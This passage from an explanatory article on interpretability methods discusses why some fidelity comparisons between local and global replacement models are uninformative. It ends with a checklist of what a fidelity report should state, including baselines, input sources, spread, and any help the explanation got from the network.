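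Comparisons are also uninformative if one explanation has access to the network's answer. A local replacement model matches the original exactly on its own prompt because its error terms correct any difference, so its 100% agreement isn't evidence that it is more faithful than a global replacement that agrees half the time. The ExplainReduce study's comparison on new data is more useful because the global formula and the local models both had to predict the network's output for the same cases.

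In *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, Takemura and Inoue (2024) extract global and local rules from models that combine many decision trees. They judge the global rules by their number and by performance measures such as accuracy, and the local rules by precision and coverage. Even though the same method produces both sets of rules, these scores can't show which set matches the model better.

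### What a fidelity report must state

Readers can interpret a fidelity figure only if they know:

- **The comparison:** the quantity compared, the formula, and any threshold or tolerance. A difference in accuracy isn't enough, although Yang and colleagues note that studies of surrogates mainly use differences in predictive performance.
- **The inputs:** their source and number, how common each class is, any cases left out, and how the test altered them. These inputs should be separate from those used to produce the explanation.
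- **A baseline:** the score of a trivial explanation on the same inputs, such as "never on" or the most common class.
- **The spread:** the worst result or the share of cases below an acceptable level, as well as the average.
- **Help from the network:** whether the explanation received true activations, error terms or the network's own answer during the test.
- **The scope:** which layers the explanation covers, what share of inputs it applies to, and how many rules or distinct explanations it uses.
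- **Other conditions:** results on unfamiliar inputs and, if the explanation describes internal steps, results after changes inside the network.
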